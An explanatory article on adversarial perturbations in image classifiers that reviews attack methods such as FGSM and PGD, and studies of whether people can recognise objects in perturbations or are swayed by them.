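# Are adversarial perturbations image-like? Perceptual and signal-level views of adversarial examples in image classifiers

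## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what would make one image-like?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make an image classifier assign the wrong label. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and people usually cannot tell it from the original. When brightened enough to see, the perturbation mostly looks like coloured static, but some researchers have found the outlines of sharks and frogs in perturbations. Others have trained working classifiers on pictures in which only the perturbation matched the label.

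In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) reported the effect in deep neural networks and gave adversarial examples their name. Attackers had already manipulated the inputs of simpler learned systems such as spam filters, but it was surprising how little a photograph had to change. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled them all ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 of a pixel's full range, or less than two steps out of 255. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a short explanation of the effect and an attack that requires only one gradient computation.

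### Scores, budgets and attacks

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers and puts out a label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, amounts to 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many papers divide by 255 and work on a scale from 0 to 1. From the pixel values the network computes one raw score, or logit, for each possible class. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, that means 1,000 logits. The class with the highest logit becomes the label, and a formula called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

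$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is the image and $y$ is the correct label. A probability of 0.99 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

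Attackers choose perturbations using the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which measures how much a small change in each pixel value alters the loss. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) credits Drucker and Le Cun with first applying the idea to neural networks, in 1991. The input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, so we can display it as an image. We can do the same with a perturbation, which is why it makes sense to ask whether one looks like a picture.

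The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is its largest single entry in absolute value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, and the L2 norm is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used an L-infinity budget of 10 and an L2 budget of 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale. Each is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average ImageNet validation image, which is about 250 for L-infinity and 50,000 for L2. But the two budgets allow different changes. In a 224 by 224 colour image, the L-infinity budget lets all 150,528 values change by up to 10. The L2 budget allows a change of about 5 in every value, or a change from 0 to 255 in about 60 of them. An L-infinity perturbation therefore tends to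 cover the whole image at even strength, while an L2 perturbation can be concentrated in the parts that matter most to the classifier, and this alone makes the two look different.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a specific one. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses them to compute the gradient. An attacker without that access can compute the perturbation on another network and rely on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Examples computed against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each caused a 20.3% error rate on a network with two layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused no errors. Examples computed against a network trained on one half of the data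 also transferred to networks trained on the other half, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one training run.

The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Close to the image, the loss is roughly a linear function of the perturbation, $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. Under an L-infinity budget the best choice for such a function is to move every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

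$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The size of each gradient entry drops out and only its sign survives. (With an L2 budget the best step is the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length, so the sizes stay in.) FGSM is crude, because the linear approximation holds only near the starting point. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times instead, moving each pixel value by one unit on the 0 to 255 scale and recomputing the gradient after every move. At a budget of 16 their rule gives 20 steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same procedure from random points within the budget and called it projected gradient descent, or PGD:

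$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for the target.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at nearly the same loss, but the angles between their end points were close to 90 degrees, about what one expects of random directions. An image therefore has a great many adversarial perturbations that are almost unrelated pixel by pixel. A figure shows only one of them, which limits what anyone can conclude from looking at it.

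Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that its weights minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget. Perturbations computed against the resulting models look much more like pictures. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the classifier's label for most images, whereas an image-dependent perturbation is computed from one image and meant only for that image.

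### Why a tiny change can move a score so far

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model. For example, suppose a classifier has 150,528 inputs and its score is a weighted sum of them, $s = w \cdot x + b$, where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Now suppose every input changes by 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, about two and a half steps out of 255.

If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, every input adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and the 150,528 inputs together raise it by about 15. If a coin toss decides each sign instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 × √150,528, or about 0.04. Both patterns have the same L-infinity and L2 norms, but the first moves the score almost 400 times as far as the second typically does. If the score is the log-odds of a two-class decision, a shift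 of 15 can take it from −7.5 to +7.5, which raises the probability from 0.06% to 99.94%.

In general, for $n$ inputs with average weight magnitude $m$, the matched pattern raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. The L-infinity size of the change doesn't depend on $n$, so an attacker can raise the score more on a larger image without making the change more visible. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography." The model responds to the signal that aligns with its weights, even when other signals are far stronger.

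The linear argument explains how strong a perturbation can be but not what it looks like, because the size of the effect doesn't depend on where the positive weights are in the image. If the 150,528 positions were shuffled, the matched pattern would still move the score by 15. The most damaging perturbation would look like a teapot if the positive weights formed the outline of one, and like static if they were scattered.

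Goodfellow and colleagues tested one trained linear model of this kind, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. For this model, the sign pattern is exactly the worst possible perturbation. With a budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and they judged that an observer would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s. So even when a model has one weight per pixel and is fitted well to simple shapes, its worst perturbation can be one that doesn't look like anything recognizable.

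The contrast between matched and random signs also holds for deep networks, even though they are not linear. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 200 ImageNet images. ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled 83% of them correctly, and 82% after every pixel value was randomly changed by +0.02 or −0.02. When an iterated attack on the same network chose the signs, with every change still exactly 0.02 in size, accuracy fell to zero. The same perturbations reduced the accuracy of three other networks, not used in the attack, from around 80% to between 58.5% and 67.5%.

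Calling a perturbation "noise" implies both that it looks like static and that it is random. The second claim is false for any perturbation that works, because the signs of its pixel changes closely follow the network. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to digits until people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right, whereas adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

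### How a perturbation becomes a figure

A perturbation has both positive and negative values, all of them tiny. If it is added to mid-grey and printed without rescaling, it looks like a flat grey rectangle. Every published picture of a perturbation therefore depends on choices about how to display it, and these choices vary.

Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the difference by 10, added 128 so that "no change" appears as mid-grey, and clipped the values to the range 0 to 255. For another network they printed the magnified absolute value, which makes brightening and darkening look the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note only that they scaled the pixel values for visibility. Plain scaling is fairly harmless because it amplifies any structure along with everything else.

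Reducing a perturbation to signs changes its appearance more. The well-known figure from Goodfellow and colleagues shows a photograph, the sign of the gradient at full contrast, and the photograph plus 0.007 times the signs. In the middle panel, each of a pixel's three colour values is at one extreme or the other, so the pixel can take only eight colours, all saturated. A gentle slope in the gradient becomes a hard edge, and where the gradient is close to zero, meaningless changes of sign appear as bright as the entries that matter most. Maiya and colleagues describe this effect in signal terms, as the sign operation moving some of the gradient's low-frequency content into high frequencies. The figure accurately shows an FGSM perturbation, which does consist of signs, but the gradient before the sign step is a much better guide to what the network responds to.

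The way a perturbation is displayed can also make it look more like a photograph than it is. Untargeted attacks often reduce the contrast of the object in the picture, which makes the perturbation a faint negative of that object. Menn and colleagues therefore multiplied such perturbations by −1 before printing them and rescaled their mean and spread to match typical ImageNet pictures. But attack code commonly clips the adversarial example to the valid pixel range, which can distort the result. A fully white pixel cannot get any brighter, so after clipping its perturbation is zero or negative, and after the inversion it prints as bright. This makes the original photograph visible in the perturbation regardless of what the network does. Menn and colleagues left out the clipping to avoid this, and they showed with a picture of a lemon that clipping made the colours and contours follow the original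 more closely.

Researchers still often describe perturbations as noise. In their survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) define a perturbation as commonly "a low magnitude additive noise-like signal", though they allow for exceptions. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to budgets of 16 or less because people notice such changes only as slight noise, if at all. But that describes a perturbation added to a photograph, which hides most of it, and doesn't establish what the perturbation looks like alone. Maiya and colleagues think a similar mistake led people to believe that perturbations consist of fine detail. In their view, people assumed that an invisible change must be high-frequency, and the early success of defences based on blurring and JPEG compression, mostly on the small images in CIFAR-10, seemed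 to confirm this.

### Four tests of "image-like"

People who disagree about whether perturbations resemble images are often applying different tests. At least four tests are in use, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

*Recognition by people.* In this test, people see the perturbation without the photograph and say what it depicts, and their answers are compared with guessing. This test is closest to the everyday meaning of "image-like", but it also depends most on the display choices above. The result depends on which perturbation is shown, too. Menn and colleagues report that perturbations from a single network look like noise, while the average of many perturbations, computed on different networks for the same photograph, shows a recognisable object. It is debatable whether the average is still "the perturbation". They argue that it is, because it still fools classifiers,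 and fools more networks than a single perturbation does.

*Photographic statistics.* Photographs have regularities that a computer can measure without a human viewer. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and most of the variation is in broad shading rather than fine grain. By this criterion, a perturbation is image-like if its own measurements are similar. The test is objective, but passing or failing it proves little. Random noise can be filtered to have the same balance of coarse and fine variation as a photograph and still look like a field of vague blotches, while a line drawing has quite unphotographic statistics even though a child can recognise what it shows.

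One test of whether a perturbation is image-like is to classify it without the photograph. The label alone is not evidence, because a classifier assigns one to any input, even static. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, proposed a stricter version. They computed all the logits for the photograph alone, the perturbation alone and the two added together, then measured how closely each of the first two sets correlated with the third. Universal perturbations passed, because their own logits largely accounted for the combined result. Image-dependent perturbations failed, even though they changed the label when added to the photograph. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that an image-dependent perturbation forms a feature of the wrong class only together with the photograph it came from.

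*Learnability.* The last test is whether a new model, rather than a human viewer or the attacked classifier, can learn from perturbations what the classes look like. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took a training picture, say of a dog, picked a target class such as cat, and computed a small perturbation that made an existing classifier output "cat". They stored the result with the label "cat" and did the same across the whole training set. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled. They then trained a fresh network on it, and that network classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy. In one version of the experiment the target classes were random, so the network must have learned the labels from the perturbations rather than from the visible objects.

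Ilyas and colleagues describe these perturbations, roughly, as carrying patterns that predict the label but are incomprehensible to humans, which would mean they pass the learnability test and fail the recognition test. The evidence for that failure is weaker than it sounds. The complete adversarial example looks mislabelled to people because the original dog hides everything else, which doesn't show whether they would recognise anything in the perturbation if it were amplified and shown alone. Menn and colleagues suggest that faint recognisable features in the perturbations may explain part of what the new network learned, so the two tests could overlap more than the headline result implies.

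A perturbation can also succeed as an attack but fail the learnability test. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point to examples, built by Nakkiran, that fool a classifier but from which a new model learns nothing that carries over to real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights, separate from perturbations that add or remove predictive patterns in the data.

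## Can people recognise objects in a perturbation?

Perturbations from a single ordinary network usually look like static, but Menn and colleagues suspected that they contain pictures obscured by noise. A network's gradient is noisy, and each network learns only some of the features that identify an object, so an attack on it alters only those features. If both the noise and the learned features differ between networks, averaging many networks' perturbations for the same photograph should cancel the noise and fill in the missing features.

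They took 270 networks trained on ImageNet from a public library. For every network they made ten copies of each photograph and added a little random noise to each copy. Attacking all the copies gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph, which they averaged:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_i\big(x + N_{ij}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $V_i$ is the perturbation that the attack computes against network $i$, and $N_{ij}$ is the noise in copy $j$, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.02 or 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, depending on the attack. There are $m = 270$ networks and $n = 10$ copies. The noise alone can change a network's label, which prevents some attacks from starting, so the logits of each noisy copy are corrected to match those of the clean photograph.

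They used three gradient-based attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes repeated steps. Carlini and Wagner's CW attack searches for a small perturbation by optimisation, and DeepFool steps towards the nearest boundary between two labels.

### Masking and generation

When any wrong label counted as success for the attack, the averaged perturbations showed the object in the photograph, such as a shark, with light and dark reversed. In what Menn and colleagues call the masking effect, this negative weakens the features that identify the shark and lowers the logit for "shark".

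In the other pattern, which they call the generation effect, the perturbation adds traits of a different class. This appears mainly in targeted attacks. When they perturbed a photograph of a hen with "cock" as the target label, the averaged perturbation made the crest larger and redder, put a green patch below the head and brightened the feathers. With "tiger" as the target, a Siamese cat got orange fur, stronger stripes and orange eyes instead of blue.

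The evidence for generation is much weaker than for masking. Menn and colleagues chose closely related classes for both ImageNet examples because there are many ways to make, say, a car look like a snake. Different networks find different ways, and averaging their perturbations cancels them out. Menn and colleagues also displayed the perturbations on top of the photograph, amplified until the largest value reached 0.5. A viewer therefore sees a hen with a bigger crest, which is easier to interpret than a crest on its own. The study didn't test whether anyone could name the target class.

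Menn and colleagues tested masking using one averaged BIM perturbation for each of 200 photographs, ten from each of 20 classes such as great white shark, lemon, teapot and ambulance. They split the perturbations into four sets of 50. Twelve people labelled each set, choosing from the 20 class names, and a label counted as correct if it named the object in the original photograph. After the highest and lowest scores in each set were dropped, the average score was 80.7%, against 5% for guessing.

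The participants did not see perturbations from a single network. Menn and colleagues lacked the resources for a full set of human tests, so they used VGG-16, which was not one of the 270 networks, as a stand-in. They halved the contrast of each perturbation, which improved VGG-16's accuracy, and took the highest of the 20 relevant logits as its answer. VGG-16 correctly labelled 56% of the averaged BIM perturbations and 38% of those from each of the other two attacks. For perturbations computed on ResNet-50 alone, its accuracy was between 4.5% and 5.5%.

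VGG-16 is a poor substitute for a person here. It did much worse than people on the averaged perturbations, so people may also see something in the single-network perturbations where it detects nothing. Its score near 5% may partly reflect a tendency of networks to give noisy images the same label. An earlier version of *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) reported that VGG-16 labelled 98.9% of 1,000 images of pure random noise "doormat". A network that gives every noisy input the same one of 20 labels will score exactly 5%, whatever faint shapes the inputs contain. On the small images of CIFAR-10, this tendency can inflate a score instead. Networks labelled averaged perturbations of cats "cat" although the perturbations had no clear outline, and some of the same networks also labelled pure noise "cat".

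Perturbations from a single network were more legible on MNIST's handwritten digits. Menn and colleagues judged that many already showed recognisable shapes, and a test network correctly labelled 18% of the BIM perturbations, 46% of the CW ones and 17% of the DeepFool ones, where guessing gives about 10%. Averaging raised the figures to 57% for BIM and 68% for DeepFool, while CW stayed about the same, at 44%. So averaging isn't always needed, at least for white strokes on a plain black background. Some averaged perturbations also contained a digit that wasn't in the original image, such as a blurred 4 in the perturbation of a 1.

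### What the averaging does

Suppose that at a typical pixel the object's pattern is one tenth as strong as the noise. Averaging $N$ perturbations leaves the pattern as it is and divides independent noise by $\sqrt{N}$. With $N = 270$ the noise shrinks by a factor of 16.4, and the pattern goes from 0.1 to 1.6 times its strength. If all 2,700 perturbations were independent, the ratio would reach 5.2. But the ten copies for one network share that network's peculiarities. If half of the noise variance belongs to the network and half to the copy, the ratio is about 2.2:

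$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.5/270 + 0.5/2700}} \approx 2.2$$

When Menn and colleagues left out the added noise and averaged one perturbation from each network, the objects were fainter but still visible, so they don't come from the noise.

Averaging preserves whatever the perturbations have in common, including patterns unrelated to the object. In the 2022 paper, Menn and colleagues averaged the perturbations over 1,000 noisy copies on a single network and saw a faint checkerboard. It became more obvious when they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.6. They suspect it is related to the grid artefacts that some network layers are known to produce. They also found bright halos around many objects in the averages over 270 networks, but could not explain them.

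The average of different networks' perturbations could show a whole shark for two reasons. Every perturbation might contain the whole shark, faintly, under noise. Or one might contain part of the fin and another part of the tail, so that the whole shark appears only when they are combined. Menn and colleagues think that both happen, since they describe averaging as removing noise and also as assembling incomplete features. They argue that the average is still a true perturbation because it fools networks, but a combination of fragments could fool networks too, so this doesn't show whether a single perturbation contains the whole shark.

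One of their experiments shows that an average of perturbations can depict an object that no single perturbation depicts. Besides gradient attacks, they tried two attacks that search by trial and error, including the One-pixel attack, which changes only a few pixels, in this case three. They ran it ten times on each network for ten photographs, and the averages again showed the object in negative. Three dots can't depict a shark, but they presumably fall on the object more often than elsewhere and push its pixels away from their original values, so 2,700 sets of them trace its shape. Gradient attacks change nearly every pixel, so each of their perturbations could hold much more of the object, but seeing the object in the average doesn't establish that they do.

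Showing people single perturbations, both raw and blurred, would test directly whether the whole object is present in each one. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, much as the experiment averaged networks. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over a block of 10 by 10 pixels reduces it tenfold, so a broad shape that began at a tenth of the noise's strength would become as strong as the remaining noise.

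### Does the visible object do the fooling?

An averaged perturbation could look like a shark but affect networks for some other reason. To compare attack strength fairly, Menn and colleagues set every change to 0.02, as in their comparison with random noise, and measured the accuracy of four networks not used in the averaging.

| Perturbation added | BIM | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on all four networks | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
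| From ResNet-50 alone, tested on the three other networks | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| From ResNet-50 alone, tested on ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Averaged over 270 networks, tested on the same three networks | 13.2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| Averaged over 270 networks, tested on ResNet-50 | 13.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% |

The averaged perturbations transfer far better than the single ones. Menn and colleagues take this as support for their view that perturbations transfer because different networks rely on some of the same recognisable features, so altering those features misleads many networks. But averaging would favour directions that many networks share whether or not people could recognise anything in them. ResNet-50's own perturbations are also the most damaging to ResNet-50, although VGG-16 could not recognise an object in them. A perturbation can apparently work very well on its own network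 even if it contains little or nothing that another network can recognise.

Menn and colleagues also used pixel-by-pixel object outlines from the ImageNet-S dataset to split each averaged perturbation into a part inside the object's outline and a part outside it. The inside parts reduced average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The outside parts reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the objects took up only about 45% of the picture. In the version without added noise, raising the perturbation size to 0.1 reduced accuracy to 11.3% for the inside parts, while accuracy for the outside parts levelled off above 61%.

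This is good evidence that perturbing the object matters more than perturbing its surroundings. It is weaker evidence about recognisable features, because Menn and colleagues defined everything inside the outline as human-identifiable. That area also includes any remaining static, and a classifier that relies mainly on the object would be more sensitive to any change there. In a more direct test in the 2022 paper, they set all the weak values in an averaged perturbation to zero, which removed most of the background noise, and what was left still made ResNet-50 classify a wallet as a mailbag. An error rate over many photographs would be more convincing than the few examples displayed.

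Masking may also leave a visible picture simply because it dims the object. An attack can stop a network from recognising a shark by making the shark fainter, and the difference between the original photograph and the fainter version looks like a shark. For example, if the shark differs from the water by 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, a change of 0.02 reduces the difference to 0.23, or by 8%. An even loss of 8% probably wouldn't cause nearly as many errors as the table shows, which suggests that the details of the pattern matter. A comparison with objects dimmed evenly by the same amount would settle this, but Menn and colleagues don't report one. In either case, people recognised the class that the attack moved away from, so the 80.7% doesn't show that anyone can recognise in a perturbation the class that the network predicts after the attack.

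If all attacks suppress the same features, their perturbations for one photograph should become more similar once the noise is removed. Menn and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Inside the object's outline, averaged perturbations from different attacks had similarities between 0.43 and 0.64, compared with 0.13 to 0.31 for perturbations from a single network. The increase fits their account, though attacks that follow gradients of the same networks would converge somewhat anyway. Even two patterns with a similarity of 0.64 share only about 41% of their squared length. The remaining differences are compatible with *Identifying Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2024), which reports a method that reconstructs the perturbation from an adversarial example and then identifies the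 attack that made it.

### Accumulating a pattern from one network

In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020), Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues got a picture from a single ordinary network by varying the photographs instead of averaging over networks. They reasoned that a perturbation for one photograph reflects that photograph's peculiarities, while one that pushes many different photographs towards the same label has to rely on what the network associates with the label in general.

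Their procedure starts from a blank perturbation and a pool of 256 random photographs. At each step it draws a batch of 32 pictures, one of which is a fixed "seed", and computes for each picture the gradient that makes the target label more probable. It combines the gradients, giving extra weight to the seed, and adds the result to the perturbation. If the perturbation's L2 norm exceeds 10 on the 0 to 1 scale, the procedure shrinks it back to 10. That limit is about 2,550 on the 0 to 255 scale, slightly above the limit of 2,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for universal perturbations. The procedure stops when the average probability of the target label reaches 0.8.

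A refinement stage then passes the perturbation itself through the network's convolutional layers and finds the regions that cause the most activity. It multiplies the perturbation by five in those regions, sets it to zero elsewhere and resumes the accumulation. This happens every 50 steps, for up to 300 steps.

For VGG-16, the perturbations contain shapes that a reader can connect with labels such as "nail" and "centipede". Different seeds give different arrangements of the same kind of shape, and similar patterns appear for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2. When Jalwana and colleagues covered part of every photograph with a uniform grey patch, the pattern concentrated in and around the patch. They left photographs of the target class out of the pool, so the shapes must come from the network's weights, not from pictures of centipedes.

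This answers one objection to Menn and colleagues, because no second network contributes any pieces. It also yields the target class, where masking yields the original object. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that their result "drastically weakens" the argument that ordinary networks are misaligned with human perception. That goes too far. Their method constructs a perturbation under conditions that favour a picture: it must work on many photographs at once, and the refinement removes weak regions and amplifies strong ones. An attacker who wants to change the label of one photograph needs none of this. So the experiment establishes that an ordinary network contains recognisable information about its classes and that gradients can extract it, but leaves open how much of that information a typical perturbation uses. (Menn and colleagues propose that adversarial training smooths a network's gradients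 in a way that resembles their averaging.)

Jalwana and colleagues did not run a recognition test either. They printed each pattern with its class name, and it is much easier to see a centipede in a pattern after reading the word "centipede".

### Guessing what the machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that had misled a network and asked them to guess the network's label. Five of the eight experiments used evolved patterns rather than perturbed photographs or objects. The patterns came from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who had used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that AlexNet confidently labelled as objects, and who had called some of them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

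In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns one at a time, each with AlexNet's label and a random label from the other 47. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone then made the task harder by offering AlexNet's first- and second-choice labels, or all 48 labels at once. Changing the question from "what did the machine answer?" to "what is this?" made little difference. Other experiments used eight images that looked like television static, digits with up to 14% of pixels altered, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered surface textures.

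For most of these experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. It was above 80% each time. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this measure reveals little about how often people agree with the network. With 48 labels and 48 images, someone guessing at random will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. By this rule, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average percentage of images on which a person and the network chose the same label.

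| Images and choice offered | People above chance, from Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement, from Dujmović and colleagues | Average if guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
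| Static-like images, match a label to one of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine possible answers | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered textures, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row but often modest. Each of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on fewer than half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chain-link fence.

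Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using a colour or a curve to rule out labels. To test this, they offered people four labels for each of ten of the evolved patterns. One group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Another 100 people chose between the network's label and three alternatives that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, even though the network's confidence in its label had been above 99% with all 1,000 labels available.

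How often people agreed with the network also depended on the image. Dujmović and colleagues had 100 people pick the most and least convincing of five evolved images for each of ten classes. Other people then labelled the chosen images, choosing between the network's label and random alternatives. They picked the network's label much more often than chance for the convincing images and less often than chance for the unconvincing ones, although the network was equally confident about both. Another experiment used images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People again agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when they were given similar-looking alternatives. So an image can mislead many networks into giving it a label that people would not naturally choose.

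Firestone reviewed the article by Dujmović and colleagues for *eLife*, which published the reviews alongside it. He argued that he and Zhou had only set out to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable, and that above-chance agreement is enough for that. He also objected to the choice of alternative labels, because if researchers pick labels that look to them like a good fit for an image, other people will naturally choose those labels too. Both points are fair. People see something related to the network's label in many of these images, but it usually isn't enough to identify the class.

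The same lesson applies to the recognition test of Menn and colleagues. Some of its 20 classes are easy to confuse, such as cab and ambulance, but a yellow oval can hardly be anything except the lemon. Adding "orange" and "tennis ball" to the list would probably lower the 80.7% score. Still, 80.7% is far above any score in the table for a comparable number of choices, so the averaged perturbations are likely to be more recognisable than the evolved patterns.

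None of these experiments showed people an ordinary, faint perturbation by itself. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the well-known panda photograph that a network classifies as a gibbon, and they attributed this to the limits of eyesight and screens. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel value that a monitor displays. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that subtle perturbations can influence how people judge a photograph, but this is different from recognising what a perturbation depicts.

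The fourth experiment of Dujmović and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They started from random pixels and applied an iterated gradient attack until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident of a chosen class. They showed 200 people three of these images together with five real photographs of the class, and asked which image contained the object. People did no better than guessing, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. Firestone accepted this result in his review, though he would again attribute it to the limits of human eyesight. Dujmović and colleagues replied that these limits can't be the main explanation for adversarial images in general, because some attacks change an object's colour or pose in ways that anyone can see. For images made of static, a simpler explanation may be that the random starting pixels hid the perturbation, much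 as a photograph does. Subtracting those pixels and amplifying the remainder would have given people a better chance of recognising the object.

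## Do perturbations change what people see in the picture?

A perturbation could affect how people see a photograph even if they can't recognise anything in the perturbation itself. To test this, researchers add the perturbation to a photograph, ask people about the result, and check whether their answers shift towards the attack's target class.

### Brief displays

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues couldn't compute a gradient through a human brain, so they computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, hoping that one that misled all ten would transfer to people. They gave each network a first layer that blurred the outer parts of the image, as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't depend on detail that people can't see. They then showed people each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds,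 followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns.

With such a short display, people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect on accuracy becomes measurable. The brain also has little time to send signals from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones, which the ten networks can't do.

Attacking ten networks together has much the same effect as the averaging that Menn and colleagues used, because it favours changes that work on many networks. In an informal demonstration with one photograph of a cat, Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations aimed at "dog" looked markedly less dog-like when they used fewer networks. Perturbations computed on ten networks therefore probably contain more recognisable structure than those computed on one.

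In each session, the 38 participants sorted pictures into two classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Some pictures had a perturbation towards the other class that changed each pixel value by at most 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is large enough to notice on a screen. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the object. On two further networks, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the network and the classes, while the flipped ones changed the label on at most 1.5% of images.

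Most people were less accurate with upright perturbations than with flipped ones: 22 of the 35 who sorted cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who sorted spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who sorted vegetables. In the cat and dog group, 29 people were also less accurate with upright perturbations than on unaltered photographs. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported this experiment again, as the first of five, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. They estimated that upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with flipped ones.

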